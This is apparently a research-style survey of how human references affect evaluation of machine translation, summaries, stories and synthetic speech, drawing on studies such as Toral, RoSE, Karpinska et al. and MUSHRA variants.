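The official reference came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual contest. It scored about seven points below Microsoft's best system and no better than the contest's winning system. If Hassan and colleagues had used it as the standard, raters would have judged the best translations by how closely they agreed with a worse one.

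The post-edit also scored significantly below the translation from scratch, which supports the concern that post-editors leave some of the machine's faults in place. A post-edit can still be a fair standard for the output it corrects, even if it isn't the best available translation.

Rating against the source did not settle whether the system had reached human parity. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) recounts that later researchers rejected Microsoft's claim because some of the Chinese text was itself a translation, the raters saw sentences out of context, and the raters were not professional translators.

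Toral then re-examined three similar claims from WMT 2019. One of them, that a Facebook system matched human translators from German to English, was based on reference-based rating. Raters used one human translation as the reference and scored a second one against it, along with the machine translations. The second human translation and the Facebook system's translation got similar scores.

This comparison was unfair because the machine's translation resembled the reference more than the second translator's did. Toral measured similarity with BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 35.9 between the machine's translation and the reference, and 21.9 between the two human translations.

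Toral therefore had two translators and one non-translator rank all three versions of 317 sentences. They saw the source and the surrounding text, but no version was marked as the reference. The table gives the percentage of sentences on which each person preferred each version; the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference / machine | 39 / 40 | 42 / 46 | 22 / 59 |
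| Second human translation / machine | 46 / 34 | 57 / 35 | 19 / 66 |
| Second human translation / reference | 49 / 35 | 56 / 37 | 30 / 40 |

Both translators preferred the second human translation to both the machine translation and the reference. So the contest had scored the best of the three translations by how closely it matched a weaker one. Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have contributed to the claim of parity, and advises against reference-based rating in general.

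The evidence fits that explanation but does not prove it. The non-translator saw no reference either, and still strongly preferred the machine translation to both human translations. Crowd workers supplied about two-thirds of the contest's ratings, so their lack of expertise could have produced the same result. Toral also changed the amount of context and the rating method, and had only three evaluators for this language pair.

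The other two claims from 2019 came from source-based rating, and they did not fully hold up either. Toral's evaluators preferred the human translation from English to Russian, where the claim was parity. From English to German, the contest had reported that the machine was better than the human translator, but the evaluators found them equal. Removing the reference does not make up for missing context or inexperienced raters.

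### When the reference is worse than the output

Reference-based rating remained in use after these disputes. Nakazawa, Novák and colleagues (2022) report that WMT still used it that year alongside another method. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) lists the choice between source and reference as unresolved.

Machine translation has since improved enough that the human reference may no longer be the best translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at WMT evaluations in which annotators marked individual errors in both the human references and the machine outputs. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the Japanese–Chinese reference came 2nd of 15, the English–Spanish one 8th of 15, and two English–German references 6th and 9th of 19.

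The language pairs changed from year to year, so the fairest comparison is English–German, the only pair in all three years. A human reference ranked first in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2024. Annotators found errors in 58.9% of the reference's segments in 2023 and 41.9% in 2024, so the fall in rank probably reflects better machines rather than worse references. But the annotators and guidelines also changed, which makes the error rates hard to compare. Across all the evaluations, 19% to 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error, though many errors were minor.

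These findings concern the quality of references, and Kim and colleagues did not test how a faulty reference affects human raters. They also say that Ma and colleagues found stronger bias with poor references, but that study found no significant evidence of reference bias.

Their main experiment tested automatic metrics, programs that score translations. They deliberately put errors into references, such as changing "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" to "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited", and checked whether the metrics gave the same output a lower score. The two most robust metrics still gave a higher score with the wrong name in about a quarter of cases.

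chrF, an older metric that counts shared sequences of characters, did so in 98% of cases, and its score rose by 43 points on average. The changed names alone don't easily explain this result, because a changed name should normally reduce the overlap between a correct output and the reference. The language model that made the swaps may have changed other wording too.

Gain and colleagues found that COMET, a popular metric, depends far more on the reference than on the source. On good German–English translations, replacing the source with an unrelated sentence lowered the average score from 0.89 to 0.85, while replacing the reference lowered it to 0.43. The gap between BLEU and the human raters in Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may behave quite differently.

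The only human test in *REBEAL* was a check on the planted errors. Native speakers of the target language saw the source with the clean and altered references side by side, and preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time. This shows people can spot these errors when they have the source and a correct version to compare, but a reference-based rater has neither. If the reference says "Picasso" and the output correctly says "Siso", the rater will probably mark the output wrong, even if they are willing to accept different wording.

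## Summaries: the same systems ranked with and without a reference

Two good summaries of an article may contain different facts, because each writer chooses what to leave out, whereas two good translations of a sentence should mean the same thing. A rater who grades summaries against a reference is therefore grading them against one writer's choices. The advantage is that the rater can read 50 or 60 words instead of the whole article.

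Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had crowd workers rate the same summaries against the article and against a reference. The two methods ranked the systems in almost unrelated orders.

### Four ways to rate a summary

The ratings come from a benchmark called RoSE and cover 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news stories whose reference summaries are the highlights the news websites published with them. The researchers collected summaries from 12 systems released between 2020 and 2022, all now obsolete. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test rated the summaries under four protocols, with three workers per summary.

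| Protocol | What workers saw with the summaries | What they judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare preference | Nothing | How good each text seems as a summary of a longer news article | 0.346 |
| Document-based | The article | Whether it covers all the important points and only those | 0.220 |
| Reference-based | The reference | How far the two texts contain similar information, in any words | 0.274 |
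| Content units | Single facts taken from the reference, with the reference for context | Whether the summary contains each fact | 0.757 |

Under the first three protocols, workers saw every system's summary of an article in one task and scored each summary from 1 to 5. The alpha for content units comes from a larger set of articles.

The workers who saw the reference did not see the article, and they answered a different question from the workers who saw the article. RoSE therefore compares two complete grading methods. It cannot show what happens when a project gives a reference to raters who have already read the article.

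### Rankings that don't match

For a system-level correlation, the researchers averaged each system's scores over all the articles and then compared the 12 averages under two protocols.

| | Bare preference | Document-based | Reference-based | Content units (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-based | 0.926 | – | −0.247 | −0.093 |
| Reference-based | −0.061 | −0.247 | – | 0.762 |
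| Length of summary | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 | −0.296 |

Workers who had the article ranked the systems almost exactly as workers without it did. Both groups favoured systems that wrote longer summaries, while workers with the reference tended to favour systems that wrote shorter ones. The references averaged 55 words, and all 12 systems wrote more than that.

With only 12 systems, the correlation of −0.247 between the document-based and reference-based rankings has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.72 to 0.38. That is too wide to show that the rankings were opposed, so the safer conclusion is that there was no clear relationship. The correlation of 0.926 is estimated much more precisely, with an interval from about 0.75 to 0.98.

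Length may explain most of the disagreement. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree among systems that write equally long summaries. If x is the document-based score, y the reference-based score and z the length, it is

(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz)/√[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

With the figures in the table, this comes to about 0.58. The estimate is rough, and its interval just includes zero, but it suggests that the two groups of workers may have agreed fairly well about content and disagreed mainly about how long a summary should be. The same adjustment leaves a correlation of about 0.74 between document-based scores and bare preference, so a shared liking for longer summaries doesn't fully explain the agreement between those two groups.

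The correlations are weaker among summaries of the same article. They average 0.070 between document-based and reference-based scores, and 0.526 between document-based scores and bare preference. Disagreement among workers limits both figures. Averaging three workers' scores raises reliability from α to roughly 3α/(1 + 2α), which gives 0.46 for document-based scores, 0.53 for reference-based scores and 0.61 for bare preference. The highest correlation one can expect between two sets of scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, or about 0.5 for both pairs. Bare preference therefore predicted document-based scores about as well as could be expected given the disagreement, while reference-based scores hardly predicted them.

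Liu and colleagues also looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples. The workers' document-based scores correlated at 0.404 with their own preferences from before they saw the article, but at only 0.188 with other people's document-based scores.

### First against the article, last against the reference

A second round of ratings included GPT-3, which was one of OpenAI's best language models at the time. GPT-3 wrote its summaries from a prompt, without further training on this dataset. The round also included T0, another general model, and BART and BRIO, two smaller models trained on CNN/DailyMail. The workers also rated the reference summaries wherever the protocol allowed.

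| Summary by | Words | Document-based | Reference-based | Bare preference | Share of content units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 3.72 | 26.8% |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 3.58 | 36.7% |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 3.51 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 3.33 | 29.5% |
| Reference | 54.9 | 2.94 | – | 2.85 | – |

GPT-3 ranked first of the four systems when workers saw the article and last when they saw the reference. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues estimate that studies of the usual size, 50 to 100 articles, often fail to detect real differences between similar systems. But GPT-3 also matched the fewest content units, which supports its last place under the reference-based protocol.

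Length cannot explain why GPT-3 scored higher than BART when workers rated summaries against the article, since the two systems' summaries averaged the same number of words. First impressions may not fully explain it either, because GPT-3's lead was, if anything, larger among workers who had the article (0.24 points) than among those who did not (0.14).

BART and BRIO had an advantage under the reference-based protocol because they had learned from thousands of summaries like the references. A system that copies a dataset's conventions, such as which facts to include and how briefly to state them, will score well against that dataset's references whether or not readers like the result.

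Workers who had the article rated these references lowest of the five sources, a worse result than the dataset references got in the chatbot ratings of Hosking and colleagues. These workers gave the references an average of 2.94, but an output that copied a reference word for word would presumably score close to 5 when rated against it.

### One fact at a time

The fourth protocol splits the reference into atomic content units, each containing a single fact and just enough context to make sense. For each sentence of the reference, the researchers wrote down the main fact first and then any others. This took two to five minutes per reference and about 150 hours in all. The workers only had to decide whether a summary contained each unit.

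The basic score is the share of units that the summary contains:

f = matched units / all units

A system could raise this score simply by writing more, so Liu and colleagues multiply it by a length penalty:

exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|)/α))

Here |s| is the number of words in the summary and |r| is the number in the reference. The constant α sets how mild the penalty is and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the penalty equals 1 and has no effect.

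Suppose a summary contains 5 of 8 units and is 80 words long, while the reference is 55 words long. Then f is 0.625. With α = 2, the penalty is exp(−0.227) ≈ 0.80, and the adjusted score is about 0.50. The researchers used α = 2 for CNN/DailyMail because it made the scores of individual summaries almost independent of their length. The same method gave α = 5 for a second dataset and α = 0.5 for a third. With α = 0.5, this summary would score 0.25.

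The penalty treats all extra words alike. If the summary originally had 55 words and scored 0.625, adding a 25-word sentence about an important point that the reference omits would lower the score to 0.50, because the sentence matches no unit. The score would drop even if every reader of the article wanted that point included.

The length penalty nearly closed the gap between two real systems. GSum wrote 78 words on average and matched 44.5% of the units, while GLOBAL wrote 56 words and matched 36.4%. After the penalty, their scores were 34.9 and 34.1 out of 100. GSum's longer summaries contained more of what the reference writers had chosen, so the workers who preferred long summaries were not responding to length alone. Whether the extra facts justify 22 more words depends on the reader.

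A football story from the dataset shows how GPT-3 could win under one protocol and lose under another. The reference reports that Chelsea got no penalty after the Arsenal goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Oscar, a Brazilian, and that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar at half-time. BRIO's summary matched seven of the nine units and GPT-3's matched three. GPT-3's summary left out Oscar's nationality and his substitution. It included television pundits' view that the collision deserved a penalty and perhaps a red card, but this didn't count as a match because it isn't in the reference. Workers shown the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33, while workers shown the reference gave GPT-3's 3.33 and BRIO's 3.66.

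The example also shows a weakness in how RoSE counts units. The collision counts twice because "David Ospina clashed with Oscar" and "David Ospina clattered Oscar" are separate units, and Oscar's nationality counts as much as the missing penalty. RoSE takes its units from one reference and weights them equally, whereas an older method, the Pyramid, took them from several references and gave them different weights.

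### Agreement came from the splitting

Workers agreed far better on content units (alpha 0.757) than on whole-summary comparisons with the reference (0.274). The reference can't explain this difference, because workers saw it in both cases. Showing workers a reference instead of the article raised alpha only from 0.220 to 0.274. Most of the gain came with the switch from a five-point rating of the whole summary to a series of yes-or-no questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the unit ratings cover more articles and use a different kind of scale.

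*ReFeed* (2025) later found a milder version of the same pattern. Three postgraduates reached an alpha of 0.63 when they matched summaries to key facts and 0.45 when they looked for factual errors in each sentence.

High agreement doesn't show that these are the right units, since every worker checks the same list. Among the three whole-summary protocols, workers agreed most (0.346) when they saw neither the article nor a reference and could judge only the summary's text. A project choosing among the three by agreement alone would have picked that one.

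Once the units exist, matching is cheap. Workers earned between $0.15 and $0.55 for each summary they checked, and a project can reuse the units for every new system. By comparison, *UniSumEval* (2024) paid more than $30,000 for detailed human ratings of 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each, though they covered three aspects of quality.

### Protection from taste, or likeness to a poor text

Liu and colleagues see the reference mainly as protection against workers' personal preferences. Without one, workers relied on preferences that had little to do with the article, and they rated longer summaries higher. The researchers warn that models trained on human feedback may learn to satisfy these preferences. With a reference, workers check whether the summary contains particular information, so their own taste matters less.

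The opposite reading is that workers with the reference judged how closely a summary resembled it, which is easier than judging quality, and that the reference itself was mediocre. On this view, GPT-3 lost because its summaries were better than the highlights, and these workers had no way to notice. The researchers partly concede this, acknowledging that a dataset's reference may not be a true gold standard. They advise using CNN/DailyMail only for suitable tasks, such as writing summaries under a strict length limit.

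RoSE's results don't show which of the two readings is right, and both may be partly right. The close match between bare preference and document-based scores casts doubt on treating document-based scores as the truth. But it doesn't prove that the workers ignored the article, because a clear, full summary might deserve a high score from both groups. The low scores of the highlights cast just as much doubt on treating reference-based scores as the truth.

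Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, reviewed how researchers collect the human ratings used to test automatic scoring programs. They found that projects show raters references mainly to save money, since raters can then skip the long source text. A reference can also make the task simpler for non-experts, because raters would otherwise have to summarise the source in their heads to judge whether a summary contains the important information. But the review concludes that the effect of references on the ratings is not well understood.

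Zhuang and colleagues (2024), cited in the review, found that raters gave a summary a lower score when a reference appeared beside it, even if the reference was false. A false reference cannot help raters recognise the right content, so the finding points to a third possibility. If the result holds generally, part of a reference's effect is to make raters stricter without helping them tell good summaries from bad ones.

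SummEval, an earlier collection of ratings, placed one reference among five model summaries in each group to give raters a common point of comparison. But *SEAHORSE* (2023) did not show raters references, so that relevant summaries would get full credit even when they differed from the reference.

The review also suggests that whether a summary is "mediocre" depends on how it will be used. It cites research in which raters found the bullet-point style of CNN/DailyMail summaries incoherent. A worker who expects a self-contained summary will mark such highlights down, although they may be adequate for someone glancing at them above a story on a news website. Dai and colleagues therefore advise projects to find out first who will read the summaries and what those people need to decide, and then to collect ratings from those readers.

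### Are human references still worth matching?

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives the second reading some support as a criticism of CNN/DailyMail, but not as a general rule about human references.

Crowd workers wrote ten additional summaries for each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. *References Matter* (2025) treats the original highlights as a system's output and scores them against these ten. On measures that count shared words and phrases, the highlights scored below all 20 systems, with one exception. This shows that the highlights differ from what people write when asked for a summary, but not that they are worse, since the measures capture only similarity.

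The study also picked one reference per article at random, ranked the 20 systems by ROUGE-1, a count of shared words, and repeated this 100 times. On average, two of these rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.51, so they put about three-quarters of system pairs in the same order. With BLEURT, a program trained on human ratings, the correlation was 0.86, or about 93% of pairs. The effect of the choice of reference thus depends on how summaries are compared with it. The content units were meant to make people compare facts instead of wording, but nobody has repeated the RoSE ratings with different references to see whether the human rankings would hold.

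Higher-quality references also scored higher in direct ratings. In another part of *References Matter*, three master's students rated four models' summaries of 48 texts, along with human summaries written to detailed guidelines. The human summaries averaged 4.22 out of 5 for relevance, and the models averaged between 4.07 and 4.26. In RoSE, the highlights had scored 0.82 points lower than GPT-3's summaries.

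The most direct test of whether human references are mediocre is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). It compared dataset references with summaries by five models that were current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included Chinese novels, EU laws and recorded scientific talks, but not CNN/DailyMail. Raters saw the source and six summaries in random order, and did not know that a person had written one of them. They ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time.

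The human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. The human summaries were shorter than the models', so these raters were not simply rewarding length. A single overall score can hide such a trade-off, which may be one reason the RoSE workers rated GPT-3 so highly.

The raters in this study also agreed well without a labelled reference. Alpha ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, against 0.220 for document-based rating in RoSE. Selection explains some of the difference, since only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test of how closely their scores followed those of experts, and the researchers later excluded raters who diverged too far from the others. Careful recruitment and separate questions for each aspect of quality appear to produce much of the agreement that a reference is supposed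 to produce.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues then paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries, with up to two hours for each and the same instructions the models had received. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five datasets. For EU laws, for example, the lead on informativeness rose from 0.45 to 0.51 points. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen the published references during training, which would have helped them in the original comparison. The new writers may also just have written better summaries than those in the datasets. In that case, a project that wants a demanding reference would do better to commission one than to use the dataset's own.

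Neither study tested whether raters grade more accurately with a good reference in view, so the case for references as a protection remains largely untested. One part of that protection, against a preference for longer summaries, is available without references. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. Asking the summarising models for a certain length was not enough, because their first drafts came within 10% of the target only 7% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers had a program count the words and send each draft back until it fitted, after which the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

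Once length was controlled, the judge models also turned out to be sensitive to the order of the two summaries. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judges relied on position because the summaries were so close in quality. These order effects fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could answer "equal" and were prompted to reflect before choosing. Human raters may behave differently, but a project can try both changes, along with a fixed length, before paying anyone to write a reference.

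## Stories: showing human writing beside model writing

A rater can check a summary against its article, but a story prompt doesn't determine what a good story must contain. One writer may respond to a prompt with a comedy and another with a ghost story, so a rater can't mark either story wrong for differing from the other. A human-written story can still show the rater what a competent response to the prompt looks like, and the rater scores it on the same scale as the model's story.

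Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested whether showing raters a human-written story changes their ratings of model-written ones. Their survey of 45 earlier papers found that more than half had crowd workers score texts on a five-point scale. Few reported what the workers were paid or how they were selected. The researchers then ran this kind of evaluation themselves, with and without a human story on the page.

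### One story or two on the page

The team took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where users write stories for one another's prompts. In one prompt, the narrator is one of ten legendary dentists who review every toothpaste, and the other nine are hunting the narrator. Each prompt came with a user's story. The researchers further trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on stories from the same forum and used it to generate the model stories. They cut all the stories to at most 150 words.

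Three Mechanical Turk workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt and likability. Some workers saw one story per task, while others saw the human and GPT-2 stories for the same prompt and scored both. No worker took part in more than one experiment. The workers did not know which text came from a machine, whereas listening tests for synthetic speech often label the reference.

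| Raters and display | Story | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story, day 1 | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, one story, day 2 | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, one story, day 3 | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, one story | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both stories | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
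| Workers, both stories | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, one story | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Karpinska and colleagues conclude that workers who see one story at a time cannot reliably tell human stories from GPT-2 stories, but their significance tests gave more mixed results. In five of the twelve comparisons between GPT-2's scores on four qualities and each day's scores for the human stories, the human stories scored significantly higher, by 0.23 to 0.31 points. The GPT-2 stories did not score significantly higher in any comparison.

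But the result depended on the day. The human stories led on coherence on days 1 and 3, on relevance on days 1 and 2, and on likability only on day 2. Likability ratings for the same human stories varied by 0.36 points between days, more than any of the five significant gaps. The tests also treat the ratings as independent, but a few workers rated more than half of the stories, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

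When raters saw both stories together, they scored the human stories higher by 0.44 points on coherence, 0.79 on relevance and 0.49 on likability, all highly significant differences. Grammar scores were almost identical. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random relevance rating of a human story would be higher than that of a GPT-2 story about 54% of the time in the one-story tasks and 67% in the paired tasks. Showing the stories together therefore helped raters tell them apart, but a single rating was still unreliable.

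### How carefully the workers read

Many workers probably did not read the stories. On average, about 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time per task was under 40 seconds, with a range of 20% to 72% across experiments. Reading 150 words at an ordinary pace takes nearly 40 seconds, and workers also had to answer four questions.

Mechanical Turk's records can overstate how long workers spend on a task, because workers can accept several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. The records show one worker averaging 360 seconds per task, but the researchers measured the time between submissions and found a median of 13 seconds. Requiring workers to have a 99% approval rate and 10,000 completed tasks barely reduced the share of hasty ratings.

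Workers were paid per task, $0.20 for one story and $0.35 for two, which encouraged speed. At $0.20, someone who takes 70 seconds earns about $10 an hour, while someone who takes 13 seconds earns about $55. The paired task paid slightly less per story, so higher pay cannot explain its clearer results.

When the researchers dropped workers with a median time under 40 seconds from the day 2 data, the human stories' coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. So part of the difference between workers and teachers came from workers who had skimmed.

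### What the English teachers noticed

The three English teachers rated all 200 human stories first and the 200 GPT-2 stories a week later. They did not know that a machine had written the second set. Although they did not see the two kinds of story side by side, they scored the human stories higher by 0.65 points on coherence, 1.28 on relevance and 0.73 on likability. Three other teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, also preferred the human stories on these three qualities.

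The teachers spent longer on the GPT-2 stories (87.3 seconds on average) than on the human ones (69.8 seconds). They reported trying to work out what the author could have meant by the strange passages. Workers spent less time on the GPT-2 stories, averaging 91.5 seconds compared with 135.3 for the human ones, though pauses between submissions make such averages unreliable.

In interviews, the teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale and had to adjust again when they started on the GPT-2 stories. They thought seeing human and GPT-2 stories side by side would have made this easier. Most crowd workers rate only one or two stories, so they never get that practice. The teachers also asked for a standard set of scoring rules.

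Discussion also helped two of the teachers reach a consensus on about 80% of the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. Some disagreements came from slips, and others from slang that was ungrammatical but suited the prompt. A human story on the same page would not necessarily have settled how to grade slang.

### Better calibration or a contrast effect?

Karpinska and colleagues argue that workers who see only incoherent model stories rate more generously, and that seeing a human story corrects how they use the scale. The scores are consistent with this. In the paired tasks, the gap was largest for relevance, followed by likability and coherence, with almost none for grammar. The teachers' gaps followed the same order, and the workers' gaps on the first three qualities were 62% to 68% as large as the teachers'.

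However, a contrast effect could produce the same pattern. People may judge a mediocre story more harshly beside a better one, even if they already understand the scale. The effect would be larger for qualities on which the stories differ, and it would not change grammar ratings.

The direction of the changes doesn't show whether contrast lowered GPT-2's scores. They fell by 0.43 points on coherence, 0.74 on relevance and 0.43 on likability compared with the one-story task. If contrast pushed the two scores apart equally, the human stories' scores would have risen above their three-day averages, and they did not. But contrast could affect mainly the weaker story, and the workers in the paired tasks may also have been slightly stricter in general.

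If workers had learned to use the scale in the same way, they should have agreed more about individual stories, but there is no sign that they did for the GPT-2 stories. Krippendorff's alpha for those stories was between 0.02 and 0.11 in the one-story tasks and between −0.04 and 0.10 in the paired tasks. The paired display made average scores better at separating human from GPT-2 writing, but a developer who trains a model on the ratings also needs to know which individual stories are good.

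The study also assumes that the human stories are better. The researchers treated them as a rough upper limit, so they counted a wider gap between human and model scores as an improvement. The teachers' ratings support that assumption for GPT-2, but the teachers had read 200 human stories before they saw any model stories, so contrast may have affected their ratings too.

A better test would show the same model story to different workers beside a good human story, a poor human story or another model story. If the model story's score falls as the story beside it gets better, workers are judging it by contrast. If the side-by-side display improves calibration, workers should agree more with one another, and with careful readers, about which model stories are best. The condition with two model stories would also show whether any second story is enough to produce these effects.

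As with translations, the distinction matters most when a project uses a fixed pass mark. If the pass mark is an average relevance score of 3, the same GPT-2 stories would pass when rated alone (3.44) and fail when rated beside human writing (2.70).

### Teachers who saw the stories mixed

Chiang and Lee (2023) provide a partial check in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*. They repeated the teacher experiment with 200 prompts from the same forum and a similar GPT-2 model. Three certified teachers rated the GPT-2 stories first and the human stories immediately afterwards. When reviewers asked why the stories were not mixed, Chiang and Lee hired three different teachers to rate the stories in random order.

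| Quality | Separate: human / GPT-2 | Gap | Mixed: human / GPT-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.76 / 3.56 | 0.20 | 3.89 / 3.88 | 0.01 |
| Coherence | 4.29 / 3.19 | 1.10 | 4.35 / 3.49 | 0.86 |
| Relevance | 3.35 / 2.38 | 0.97 | 3.71 / 2.37 | 1.34 |
| Likability | 3.78 / 2.59 | 1.19 | 3.46 / 2.89 | 0.57 |

Mixing the stories widened the gap for relevance but narrowed it for the other three qualities. Teachers therefore don't need frequent reminders of human writing to prefer it to GPT-2's. Reversing the order used by Karpinska and colleagues didn't remove the preference either, so order can't be the only cause.

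The comparison provides less evidence about contrast. The teachers in the separate condition still remembered the GPT-2 stories when they scored the human ones, and Chiang and Lee note that people compare each text with earlier ones. In the mixed condition, each story had its own page, so no teacher saw two stories for the same prompt side by side. With only three teachers in each condition, differences in personal taste could also account for much of the change in likability. The paired display was supposed to help hasty crowd workers, but the experiment did not involve any.

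### When the model's story is as good or better

Newer models undermine the assumption that the human story sets the upper limit on quality. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 prompts to 100 students and to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Each of 380 readers then read one of the 200 stories. Readers found the human and ChatGPT stories equally novel and entertaining, but felt less drawn into the story world of the ChatGPT ones.

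Later results favour the models more clearly. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 people to rate short stories for quality and engagement. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and higher still when participants believed a person had written them. Readers still valued human authorship more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

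*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) offers the most useful comparison for calibration. Three AI models and writers from leading US graduate programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order, without labels, and chose the better one. The readers were 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated people.

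The table gives odds ratios for writing quality. Values above 1 favour the AI passage and values below 1 favour the human one. The second row covers a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had trained further on each author's complete works.

| AI passages | Trained writers: odds ratio | Trained writers: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.82 | 0.08 |
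| ChatGPT trained on the author | 1.87 | 0.67 | 5.42 | 0.12 |

By the standard of the 2021 study, the general readers would count as badly calibrated, because they preferred the model's text even with a human passage beside it. The trained writers would count as well calibrated in the first row and badly calibrated in the second, which makes little sense because they agreed with one another more in the second. We can therefore no longer judge whether raters are using the scale well by whether they prefer the human text.

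The general readers' low kappas also show that a human example does not make untrained readers agree about quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, while experts switched their preference from human to AI writing after the extra training. Both studies used 28 trained writers and 50 authors, so they may share data.

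Labelling the human text may also change how raters score it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which ratings of ChatGPT's creative writing fell by 6.2% on average when readers learned that AI had written it. *Know Your Author* (2026), however, found no significant effect of labels on ratings of short fiction. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), judge models chose a GPT-4 text more often when the researchers falsely labelled it as human. If raters are meant to judge the writing, a project should therefore leave the labels off, as Karpinska and colleagues did.

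A companion story can still help even if it isn't better than the model's. Suppose a lenient worker adds half a point to every score. Subtracting the companion's score from the model story's score removes that half point, so a project can compare batches rated by different workers if it uses the same companions each time. This would correct for shifts like those between the three days of human ratings, though each subtraction adds the random error of a second rating. The difference measures only how far the model's story is above or below its companion, so a weak companion makes any model look good. For a more demanding standard, experienced readers could choose the companions from a mixed pool of human and model stories without knowing who wrote them.

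## Synthetic speech: telling listeners which recording is the reference

Unlike the story experiments, tests of text-to-speech systems often label the human recording as the reference. Listeners hear it and score synthetic versions of the same sentence. A synthetic voice can read the sentence well with different pauses, stress and pitch, so the label may lead listeners to mark down good speech for being different.

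### How a MUSHRA test works

Many of these tests follow a design called MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". A listener hears the labelled reference and several unlabelled clips, switches between them freely, and scores each clip from 0 to 100. Most of the clips come from the systems under test. Another is a copy of the reference, and at least one is an anchor, a deliberately degraded clip that gives listeners a fixed point lower on the scale.

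The rules come from *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Its main purpose was to test audio compression, where every system tries to reproduce the original sound and any audible difference is a fault. The ITU expects faults to be obvious and warns that the results may be invalid if most scores fall between 80 and 100.

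The ITU instructs listeners to give at least one clip 100, because one of the clips is an untouched copy of the reference. Researchers drop anyone who scores that copy below 90 on more than 15% of items. This rule makes sense for tests of compression, since someone who hears serious damage in an exact copy of the original is probably guessing. But a synthetic clip is a new performance of the sentence, and a listener may prefer it to the human recording. A listener who gives the reference 100 can't score the synthetic clip any higher.

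Suppose 60 of 100 listeners give the human recording 95 and a synthetic voice 75, while the other 40 give the human recording 80 and the synthetic voice 90. On average, the human recording leads by 8 points. The exclusion rule removes the 40 listeners who preferred the synthetic voice, and the lead grows to 20 points. The rule is based on the assumption that the reference is best, so it counts anyone who regularly disagrees as careless.

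### The same test without the label

Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, compared versions of the test with and without a label telling listeners which recording was the reference. They collected 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil. Each listener rated five clips for each of 100 sentences: the human recording, an anchor, and one clip each from the text-to-speech systems FastSpeech 2, VITS and StyleTTS 2.

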